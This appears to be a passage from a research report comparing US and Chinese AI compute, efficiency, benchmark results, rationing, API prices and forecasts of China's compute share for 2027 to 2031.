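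K3 probably owed more of its improvement to scale. Its estimated training compute was about seven times K2's. Multiplying that by Moonshot's 2.5-fold efficiency gain gives an 18-fold increase in effective compute, compared with the 15-fold yearly growth assumed for the American frontier. That difference would shorten Moonshot's lag by only about a month. The two measures of efficiency may not match exactly, since Moonshot doesn't say which tests it used or whether its figure includes post-training.

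Prices are also some evidence against a large Chinese advantage in efficiency, which should have let Moonshot charge much less than OpenAI for K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, while the less capable DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) similarly contrasts K3 with R1, which was famous for being cheap. The evidence is weak because prices also depend on profit margins and chip scarcity, but it fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that clever methods save much more compute below the frontier than at it.

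The AI Futures Project doubts that a larger supply of researchers could make Chinese methods better, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of AI progress, a thousand-fold increase in research talent speeds progress up only 25-fold. A Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make very little difference by comparison.

### How American compute is divided

American compute is spread across many companies and uses, so no single developer can put the national total into one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

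| Developer | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the 20 million sold worldwide. Much of the rest went to recommender systems, other cloud customers and smaller developers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users.

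This narrows the gap only if Chinese compute is more concentrated. OpenAI had about 10% of the compute that Chinese developers weren't using. If one Chinese developer had 10% of China's estimated 2.8 million H100e, it would have 280,000, and OpenAI would have about six times as much, the same ratio as between the totals. At that ratio, the formula gives a lag of about eight months, which is within the measured range. ByteDance or Alibaba might have that much for AI development, but no public estimate confirms it.

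The companies behind several of the strongest Chinese models seem to have much less compute than OpenAI. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek, which had about 24,500 at around the same time, based on SemiAnalysis' chip count.

The gap in spending is even wider. Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Z.ai combined more than ten-fold in 2025, although its compute bill was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion. If half of OpenAI's bill went to research, its research spending was about $8 billion, 22 times the two Chinese companies' combined $357 million. The Chinese figures cover slightly earlier periods, when budgets were smaller, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. But dividing the national totals among companies clearly doesn't remove the gap, and for these developers it makes the short capability lag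 more surprising.

### Benchmarks that overstate parity

Public tests may make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can prepare for them. But the cybersecurity tests on which K3 did badly may exaggerate the gap that ordinary users would see, because testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that private questions or hidden answers determine 60% of the score. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro still led on one coding test but scored 37% on a set of difficult expert questions, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

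The wider gap doesn't measure how much public tests had overstated Chinese models' abilities, because Artificial Analysis changed what its tests covered as well as how secret they were. It gave more weight to long scientific and coding tasks, and removed a test of office work on which the original K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8.

Benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' abilities can explain why some rankings put those models only weeks behind. They explain less of the difference between 13 months and six, because the US government's evaluations included private tests and still found lags of six to eight months. Benchmarks could account for the whole difference only if the true lag were about twice as long as these evaluations suggest.

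### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Some commentators argue that export controls caused the efficiency. A developer with few chips has more reason to save compute, and Epoch AI notes that failed experiments with a new design cost less when the training runs are small. DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's slow connections are one example.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for this view. After the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, toward compression, more efficient fine-tuning and inference, and running models on small devices. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese programmers also made an extra 0.143 copies of each open language-model project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects.

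The timing is consistent with the controls causing the change, but Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Chinese companies might have moved toward cheap, open models anyway to win customers. The research is also mostly about adapting or running existing models cheaply, so progress on it wouldn't necessarily reduce the cost of training a frontier model.

Scarcity also hinders research. American developers have the compute to test more ideas, and Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as effectively as small developers did, while Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, used it 60 times as effectively as they did. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect small models and strong teacher models, but the comparison provides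 no evidence that scarcity makes developers efficient.

ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026). ByteDance is also not among the seven companies Anthropic named. If its models needed more compute than DeepSeek's to reach the same level, distillation could be the reason, but the scarcity view would also explain this because ByteDance has more chips than DeepSeek.

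A sudden loss of access to American models would separate the explanations better. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. If Chinese developers have mostly been following American models, their lag should grow over the next few generations, while any efficiency gained from their own methods should remain. This test won't work if they have switched to OpenAI's models, as The Information's sources claim.

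Researchers could also measure how much compute Chinese model designs save on their own. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published much of their designs, so an independent group could train small models with and without these designs, using the same data and no outputs from American models. But American developers may have equally good methods that they haven't published, and only a comparison with those would show whether Chinese developers are ahead.

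## Does the compute gap show in use rather than in test scores?

The gap shows in some kinds of use but not in others. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and DeepSeek restricted its free users that November. Both companies said they were short of computing power. Chinese developers also have far less compute for experiments, and Chinese cloud companies have few customers abroad. But most Chinese models are cheaper than American ones, new ones still come out often, and many foreign companies run them on their own chips.

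### Heim's argument

In the April 2025 essay that forecast parity between Chinese and American models, Heim also argued that parity would matter less than people thought. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train one. He compared compute to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer units, pays more for each and has little capacity left to try new products.

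Heim also describes AI systems as virtual employees. He argues that with ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many to work.

That number depends on model size as well as compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters. According to Goujon and colleagues, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the largest American models have 800 billion. If he is right, generating one token with such a model takes about 16 times as much computation as with V4-Pro. The American lead in usable compute was at most six to one at the end of 2025, so China could in principle run more copies of V4-Pro than the United States could of its largest models. But V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and American companies also run small models. Heim's argument is therefore strongest when the copies being compared are equally capable.

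It implies several predictions that could turn out wrong.

| If compute is scarce, Chinese developers should | Evidence against this would be |
|---|---|
| Ration access | New models open to every customer who wants them |
| Charge more | Lower prices for similar ability |
| Release models less often | A pace close to the American one |
| Run fewer experiments | Research budgets close to American ones |
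| Serve few customers abroad | Large Chinese cloud businesses overseas |

### Rationed access

Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026 and suspended new consumer subscriptions on July 19. It said requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its cluster close to capacity, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). The company reserved its compute for existing subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that it also split its membership into separate plans for general use and programming to spread the load more evenly.

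The suspension fits Heim's distinction between training a model and serving it. About 10,000 H100e could have completed K3's estimated pre-training in two months. At 10% utilization, the same chips could generate about 4.8 million K3 tokens per second, enough for roughly 60,000 simultaneous answers at 80 tokens per second each, ignoring the compute needed to read users' prompts. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute expected Moonshot to need billions of dollars of chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of users, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

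However, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AP (2026) that the shortage was probably due mainly to Moonshot's failure to anticipate K3's popularity, though the company also lacked enough chips for the surge.

A launch is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's limits, which began on November 15, 2026, two months after V4.1-Flash came out. In app notices, DeepSeek blamed "insufficient compute" for two restrictions, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). Users could no longer continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity, and the app read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) adds that some users reached a daily limit in under two hours.

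But free users are the easiest for DeepSeek to turn away. The company has no paid consumer plan, and Liang told investors that it had once considered closing its consumer products, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The limits could also be preparation for charging users. Yicai Global reports that a developer found quota-management code and a reference to a "coding plan" on DeepSeek's website. Moonshot's suspension is better evidence of a compute shortage because the company turned away people who wanted to pay.

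American companies ration too. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* reports that OpenAI limits access to Ultrafast, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens per second, to selected customers and has a waitlist for everyone else. But a waitlist for a premium service is a milder restriction than closing the ordinary service to new customers.

The evidence on speed is mixed. The Korea Times reports that many early users found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. Artificial Analysis measured K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, at about 81 tokens per second, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The company measured the standard GPT-5.6 Sol at 65, although OpenAI had newer models by the time K3.1 Pro came out in October.

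### Prices

If scarce compute made Chinese models expensive, the prices developers charge for access through their programming interfaces (APIs) should reflect this. Most of the prices below come from Gordon and from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). V4-Pro's launch price is inferred from DeepSeek's later 75% cut.

| Model | Developer's country | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
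| Claude Fable 5 | US | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | US | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at launch | China | $3.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after the cut | China | $0.87 |

The table mostly counts against the prediction. V4-Pro is also cheap to run on a whole set of tasks. The AI Track's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Price Cut Made Permanent At 75%* reports that running the Artificial Analysis index cost about $268 on V4-Pro, about 12 times that on GPT-5.5 and about 19 times that on Opus 4.7. Both American models are more capable, so V4-Pro's discount against an equally capable model would be smaller.

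The discount is much smaller for the strongest Chinese models. K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, and the original K3 cost nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek said it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro at launch as for the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. It expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 systems in the second half of 2026. But it made a 75% price cut permanent in May, before those shipments were due. Either its supply improved early, or it accepted a lower margin to win customers.

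The cost of computation doesn't explain the price differences among Chinese models either. K3 has about twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, but its output cost 17 times as much. Moonshot might have set a high price because its chips were scarce. If so, companies with better access to chips should have been able to charge less once they could download K3. By July 27, seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot. This suggests that K3 is costly to run anywhere, but hosts may also have been covering license fees, since Moonshot requires larger commercial users to sign a separate agreement.

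Compute has become more expensive outside China too. In spring 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud providers raised API prices by as much as 463%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. The price of high-bandwidth memory had risen more than six-fold in six months. A high price in China is therefore not necessarily a result of export controls.

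### Slower releases

Goujon and colleagues cite Epoch AI's count of 45 notable models from the United States and 31 from China in 2025. American companies spent about ten times as much on data centers as Chinese companies that year, so compute doesn't determine the number of releases. The count is a rough measure, because a model can qualify through citations or wide use without being large.

Caixin reported in November 2026 that model releases were slowing and that several Chinese companies were turning to applications and agent software for growth. The dates of individual releases don't clearly show a slowdown. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after K3. But K3.1 Pro is K3's base model with more reinforcement learning. New base models take longer. Kimi K3 came 12 months after K2, and DeepSeek-V4 came 16 months after V3. The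 time between base models is therefore a better measure of whether compute is slowing Chinese developers down than the total number of releases.

### Fewer experiments

The research budgets of Chinese developers fit Heim's prediction well. OpenAI has spent more than 20 times as much on research compute in a year as either Z.ai or MiniMax.

Serving users may widen this gap. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting daily demand already took up "the vast majority of our compute", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025. If a Chinese company had a tenth of OpenAI's compute and used 80% of it to serve users, it would have one twenty-fifth as much left for research as OpenAI.

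According to Goujon and colleagues, Liang also said that a laboratory with less compute runs fewer experiments and gives its researchers fewer chances to develop, so good researchers prefer laboratories where compute doesn't limit their work.

### What executives say about scarcity

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | Daily demand leaves little compute for next-generation research |
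| January 2026 | Tang Jie, Z.ai | The gap may be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models |
| January 2026 | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | China must improve its chipmaking, but the leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese |
| Early 2026 | Yutong Zhang, Moonshot | The company couldn't simply scale up compute, so it concentrated on research and efficiency |
| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | China's gaps in talent, models and applications all come from a lack of compute |

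(Liang's remarks come from the leaked investor meeting that Tech Buzz China dates to July. Goujon and colleagues and Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) put the meeting in May, and Trivium China dates the leak to July 23.)

These executives have reasons to stress the scarcity of chips, which makes their models look more impressive, excuses a lag behind American companies and supports requests for money. They also have a reason to deny it, since customers may avoid a supplier that can't guarantee service. Liang blamed the American lead on compute when he spoke to investors, but he also told them that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its larger competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk. He had no obvious reason to invent such a legally risky claim, though he may have wanted to reassure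 investors about supply.

The statements are consistent, and no executive in the table claimed that China had enough compute. But the statements are weaker evidence than the research budgets, because none of the speakers disclosed how many chips their company had.

### Service abroad

Heim predicted that less compute would limit China's ability to provide AI services and export AI chips to other countries. This has largely happened. Goujon and colleagues find that Chinese cloud companies have been almost absent from the global market for AI computing. Huawei tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, with little success. Scarcity is only part of the cause, because the United States has also pressed other governments not to buy Chinese chips, and buyers risk losing access to American ones.

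Chinese models have done much better abroad than Chinese clouds. In 2025, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, compared with 31% for American models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by sending engineers' requests to GLM-5.2 and a Kimi model by default.

A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model supplies the chips to run it, so China's chip shortage doesn't limit this kind of use. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how Moonshot can turn other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage this way. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying China compute doesn't preserve an American lead, citing the popularity of Chinese models, which made up four of the six most used on OpenRouter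 in April 2026.

Heim's essay doesn't account for this route. But when Chinese developers' models run on other companies' chips, the developers gain more influence than income, because permissively licensed models earn little direct revenue. Moonshot's recurring revenue was only a little over $200 million a year in the spring of 2026, according to its financial adviser. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a user may download a model and hardly run it.

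### Idle chips and token counts

Chinese data centers can have idle chips while Chinese developers run short. If only 20% of the fleet is in use on average, as ChinaTalk assumed, more than 2 million of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese developers are idle. Some of these would be reserves for busy hours.

Many of the other idle chips may be unsuitable for large models. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Storing them would take 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and users' conversations would need additional memory. A regional computing center with a few dozen older chips could run one or two copies at most, and probably slowly. Moonshot may also have no contract with the owners of the idle chips, or its software may not run well on those chips.

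The number of tokens that each country serves is an imperfect test of Heim's argument, because some models need far more compute per token than others. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week ending November 15, more than any other model. With 8 or 16 billion active parameters and 10% utilization, that would take between 16,000 and 31,000 H100e. The same number of K3 tokens would take about 200,000 H100e. The requirement for V4.1-Flash is probably lower than this estimate, because hosts can store and reuse the results for text that a customer sends repeatedly.

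OpenRouter also covers only its own customers, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or a Chinese chatbot directly. Its rankings count a Chinese model as Chinese even if an American company runs it on American chips. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a model that reasons at length may need several times as many tokens for the same task. A useful comparison would count completed tasks of similar difficulty and record whose chips were used.

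## What do current forecasts say about 2027 to 2031?

Forecasters disagree about whether China's share of the world's AI compute will rise or fall. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's production implies that the share will fall through 2028 unless China gets large amounts of foreign memory or foreign chips. The forecasts of a rising share either measure compute in gigawatts, which makes China's share look larger, or concern the 2030s, when China may be able to make advanced chips in large numbers.

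The main forecasts come from the market-research firm IDC (2025), Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project, McGuire, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) and Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about AI and Europe. Only Europe 2031 gives China's share of global AI compute for a year after 2027, so comparing the others takes some arithmetic.

| Source | Published | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | China has 2,782 EFLOPS in 2028 | Sales of AI servers keep growing about 30% a year |
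| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Huawei makes about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 | Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | China has about 15% of AI compute in 2031, in gigawatts | World growth slows, and existing trends in China continue |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | China makes many of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s | The United States keeps enforcing its controls poorly |
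| Anthropic, first scenario | May 2026 | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 | The United States tightens controls and curbs distillation |
| Anthropic, second scenario | May 2026 | American models are a few months ahead in 2028 | The loopholes stay open or controls loosen |
| McGuire | December 2025 | H200 imports in 2026 exceed what China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 | Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 |

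### What 2,782 EFLOPS would mean

IDC forecasts that China will have 2,782 EFLOPS of AI compute in 2028, equal to about 2.8 million H100e at 16-bit precision. That would be 2.7 times its 2025 figure of 1.04 million H100e. IDC calculates China's total from its data on server sales and the 16-bit speed of the AI chips in those servers.

China's share would still fall sharply, because the world's stock is growing much faster. The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and applies two growth rates, a doubling each year and the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI finds in chip sales.

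| End of | China (IDC) | Share if the world stock doubles yearly | Share if it grows 2.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.04 million | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2026 | 1.46 million | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 2027 | 2.02 million | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 2028 | 2.78 million | 1.7% | 0.9% |

These percentages are probably too low, because IDC has repeatedly underestimated China. IDC raised its forecast for 2027 from 1,117 EFLOPS in its previous edition to 2,020 in the 2025 edition, but China's official total passed 2,020 in June 2026, 18 months early. If the official total grew from there at the 39% a year that IDC expects after 2025, it would reach about 5,000 EFLOPS at the end of 2028. That would be 1.6% to 3.1% of the world's compute, still well below today's share.

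By contrast, IDC forecast that China's share of world spending on AI servers would rise from 16% in 2025 to 25% in 2028, but that rise depends on a forecast of world spending that is already far too low. IDC expected the whole world to spend $223 billion in 2028, and Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

### Huawei without foreign memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, including chips with foreign HBM or slower memory. It expects about 1% in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the 2028 forecast counts only chips with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei's percentage would double from about 0.5% in 2026.

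The 1% figure is therefore closer to a low case than a central forecast. Huawei could keep making chips with slower memory, although its published plans don't include any such chips after the current generation.

Epoch AI expects the memory maker CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. That would be enough for Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

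More memory alone won't close the compute gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips improve faster, so its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total compute in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

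Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei, but probably not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei had ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, it could make the equivalent of about 11 million H100s in 2028, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost over $40 billion, more than three times the $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an industry analysis, is more optimistic. It expects China to make HBM4, the newest type of memory, by 2028 and to become independent in AI chips in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's technical forecast is similar. It thinks Huawei's own plans imply memory nearly as good by late 2028. It is harder to predict how much of this memory Chinese factories can make, and China could become independent of foreign suppliers while still producing far less than it needs.

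Past trends in memory bandwidth are also a poor guide. In July 2025, Epoch AI noted that Chinese chips could match Western ones within a generation if recent trends continued. At the time, Nvidia's best chip had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's, but Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 5.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

### Why one forecast has China's share rising

Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of global AI compute will rise from about 11% to about 15%, a trend it takes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the AI Futures Project's own numbers, which rise from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% at the end of the decade. The two forecasts are therefore not independent evidence that the share will rise.

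China's share also depends on the unit, and is currently only about 5% in H100e. If Chinese chips' disadvantage in power use stays the same, 15% of the world's gigawatts would be about 7% of its H100e. If their power use relative to foreign chips doubled, it would be under 4%, lower than today. That could happen, since Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its previous generation.

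Slower growth elsewhere would make it easier for China to gain share. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 gigawatts in 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. It attributes most of the slowdown to an expected shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips.

China would need about 56 gigawatts to have 15% of the 2031 total. If all of it powered chips as efficient as the Ascend 950s planned for Huawei's Horinger site, that would be about 15 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030 alone, but only under optimistic assumptions, including an 18-fold increase in China's HBM production from the end of 2026. So Europe 2031's forecast is possible on Epoch AI's numbers, but it requires Chinese memory makers to increase production very quickly.

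### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's scenarios are more about model capability than the amount of compute. In the first, the US government has tightened controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models, and the lead is growing. In the second, the government has left these routes open or loosened controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

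Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario. It also competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so the scenarios are partly an argument for its preferred policy.

The best Chinese models were four to eight months behind on most broad tests in mid-2026. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose this ratio also held for training runs, and that each year American training compute grew fivefold and better methods tripled the effect of each FLOP. China would then lag by about 11 months, just short of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require a ratio of 225 to 1.

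Slower growth would make the longer lag more plausible. If American training compute only doubled each year, an 11 to 1 compute advantage would mean a lag of about 41 months, and a 24-month lag would require only a 4 to 1 advantage. But these calculations assume that Chinese developers get no more from each FLOP than American ones, and so far they seem to have got several times as much. Anthropic's first scenario therefore probably depends on stopping most distillation as well as widening the compute gap.

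ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a similar essay in January 2025, in which he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. When the decisive period comes also matters for the compute forecasts, since the AI Futures Project accepts that China will be "in a strong position" if it comes in the 2030s.

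### What would change the forecasts

Five assumptions explain most of the disagreement among the forecasts, and each can be checked against a figure that companies, officials or outside analysts can estimate.

| Assumption | Effect on China's share | Figure to watch |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT makes HBM faster than expected | Raises it | More than 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 |
| China masters advanced chipmaking tools | Raises it, mostly after 2030 | A Chinese chip with more than about 140 million transistors per square millimeter in one layer |
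| Nvidia sells China millions of H200s | Raises it quickly | Nvidia's revenue from China, which would be about $77 billion for 3 million chips |
| The United States limits rented compute | Lowers the share China uses, but not the share it owns | The number of chips that US licenses allow foreign data centers to rent to Chinese companies |
| American companies run short of power | Raises it if world growth slows | Growth in operating data-center capacity compared with growth in chip sales |

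**Chipmaking tools.** Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the finest circuits, and China can't buy them. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces its export controls and extends them to key equipment and components.

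Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of circuits, but it doesn't plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack than small ones. If 70% of Huawei's small phone chips work, about half of two-chip stacks will have two working chips. At the same defect rate, 12% of chips the size of a large AI processor would work, and only about 1% of stacks. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with denser circuits in 2028.

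One early sign is growing Chinese demand for the bonding machines that stacking requires. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. This is weak evidence about AI chips, because buyers can use the machines for other products.

McGuire's 3 million H200s would have changed the ratio of American to Chinese compute much more than any plausible increase in Huawei's output. If the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 72% is in the United States, the American total is 36 million. China should have about 3.6 million within its borders, a ratio of 10 to 1. Another 3 million H200s would have reduced that to 5.5 to 1, or to 5 to 1 if they had been diverted from American customers.

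Nvidia sold only about 95,000 chips before it stopped shipments. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would bring the ratio down to about 8.6 to 1. Later sales would matter less because the H200 is getting old and the world's stock is growing. Three million are 6% of a stock of 50 million, but the 4.5 million that McGuire assumed for 2027 would be less than 4% of 125 million.

China would also have to pay for the chips. McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies will invest nine times as much as their Chinese competitors in 2027, up from seven times in 2025. He attributes the low Chinese spending mainly to the lack of chips, so spending could rise quickly if large chip sales to China resumed.

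**Rented compute.** Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, which was 5% of the world's stock. If they rented the same amount at the end of 2027, it would be under 1%. The new US limits on foreign data centers could therefore reduce the share of compute that China uses without taking away any existing capacity, as long as they stop Chinese companies from renting the roughly 5 million more H100e they would need to keep pace.

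**Electricity.** China has far more spare power than its AI chips can use. *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare grid capacity by 2030. That is more than *Europe 2031* forecasts all the world's AI compute will use in 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028, which would need less than 4 gigawatts.

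A power shortage in the United States could still raise China's share by slowing the growth of American compute. The United States added about 60 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with about 540 in China, according to estimates from the same dashboard. Both figures include solar and wind, which run only part of the time. But American companies that can't find power at home could install their chips in other countries. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Installing chips there would lower the share located in the United States without raising China's.
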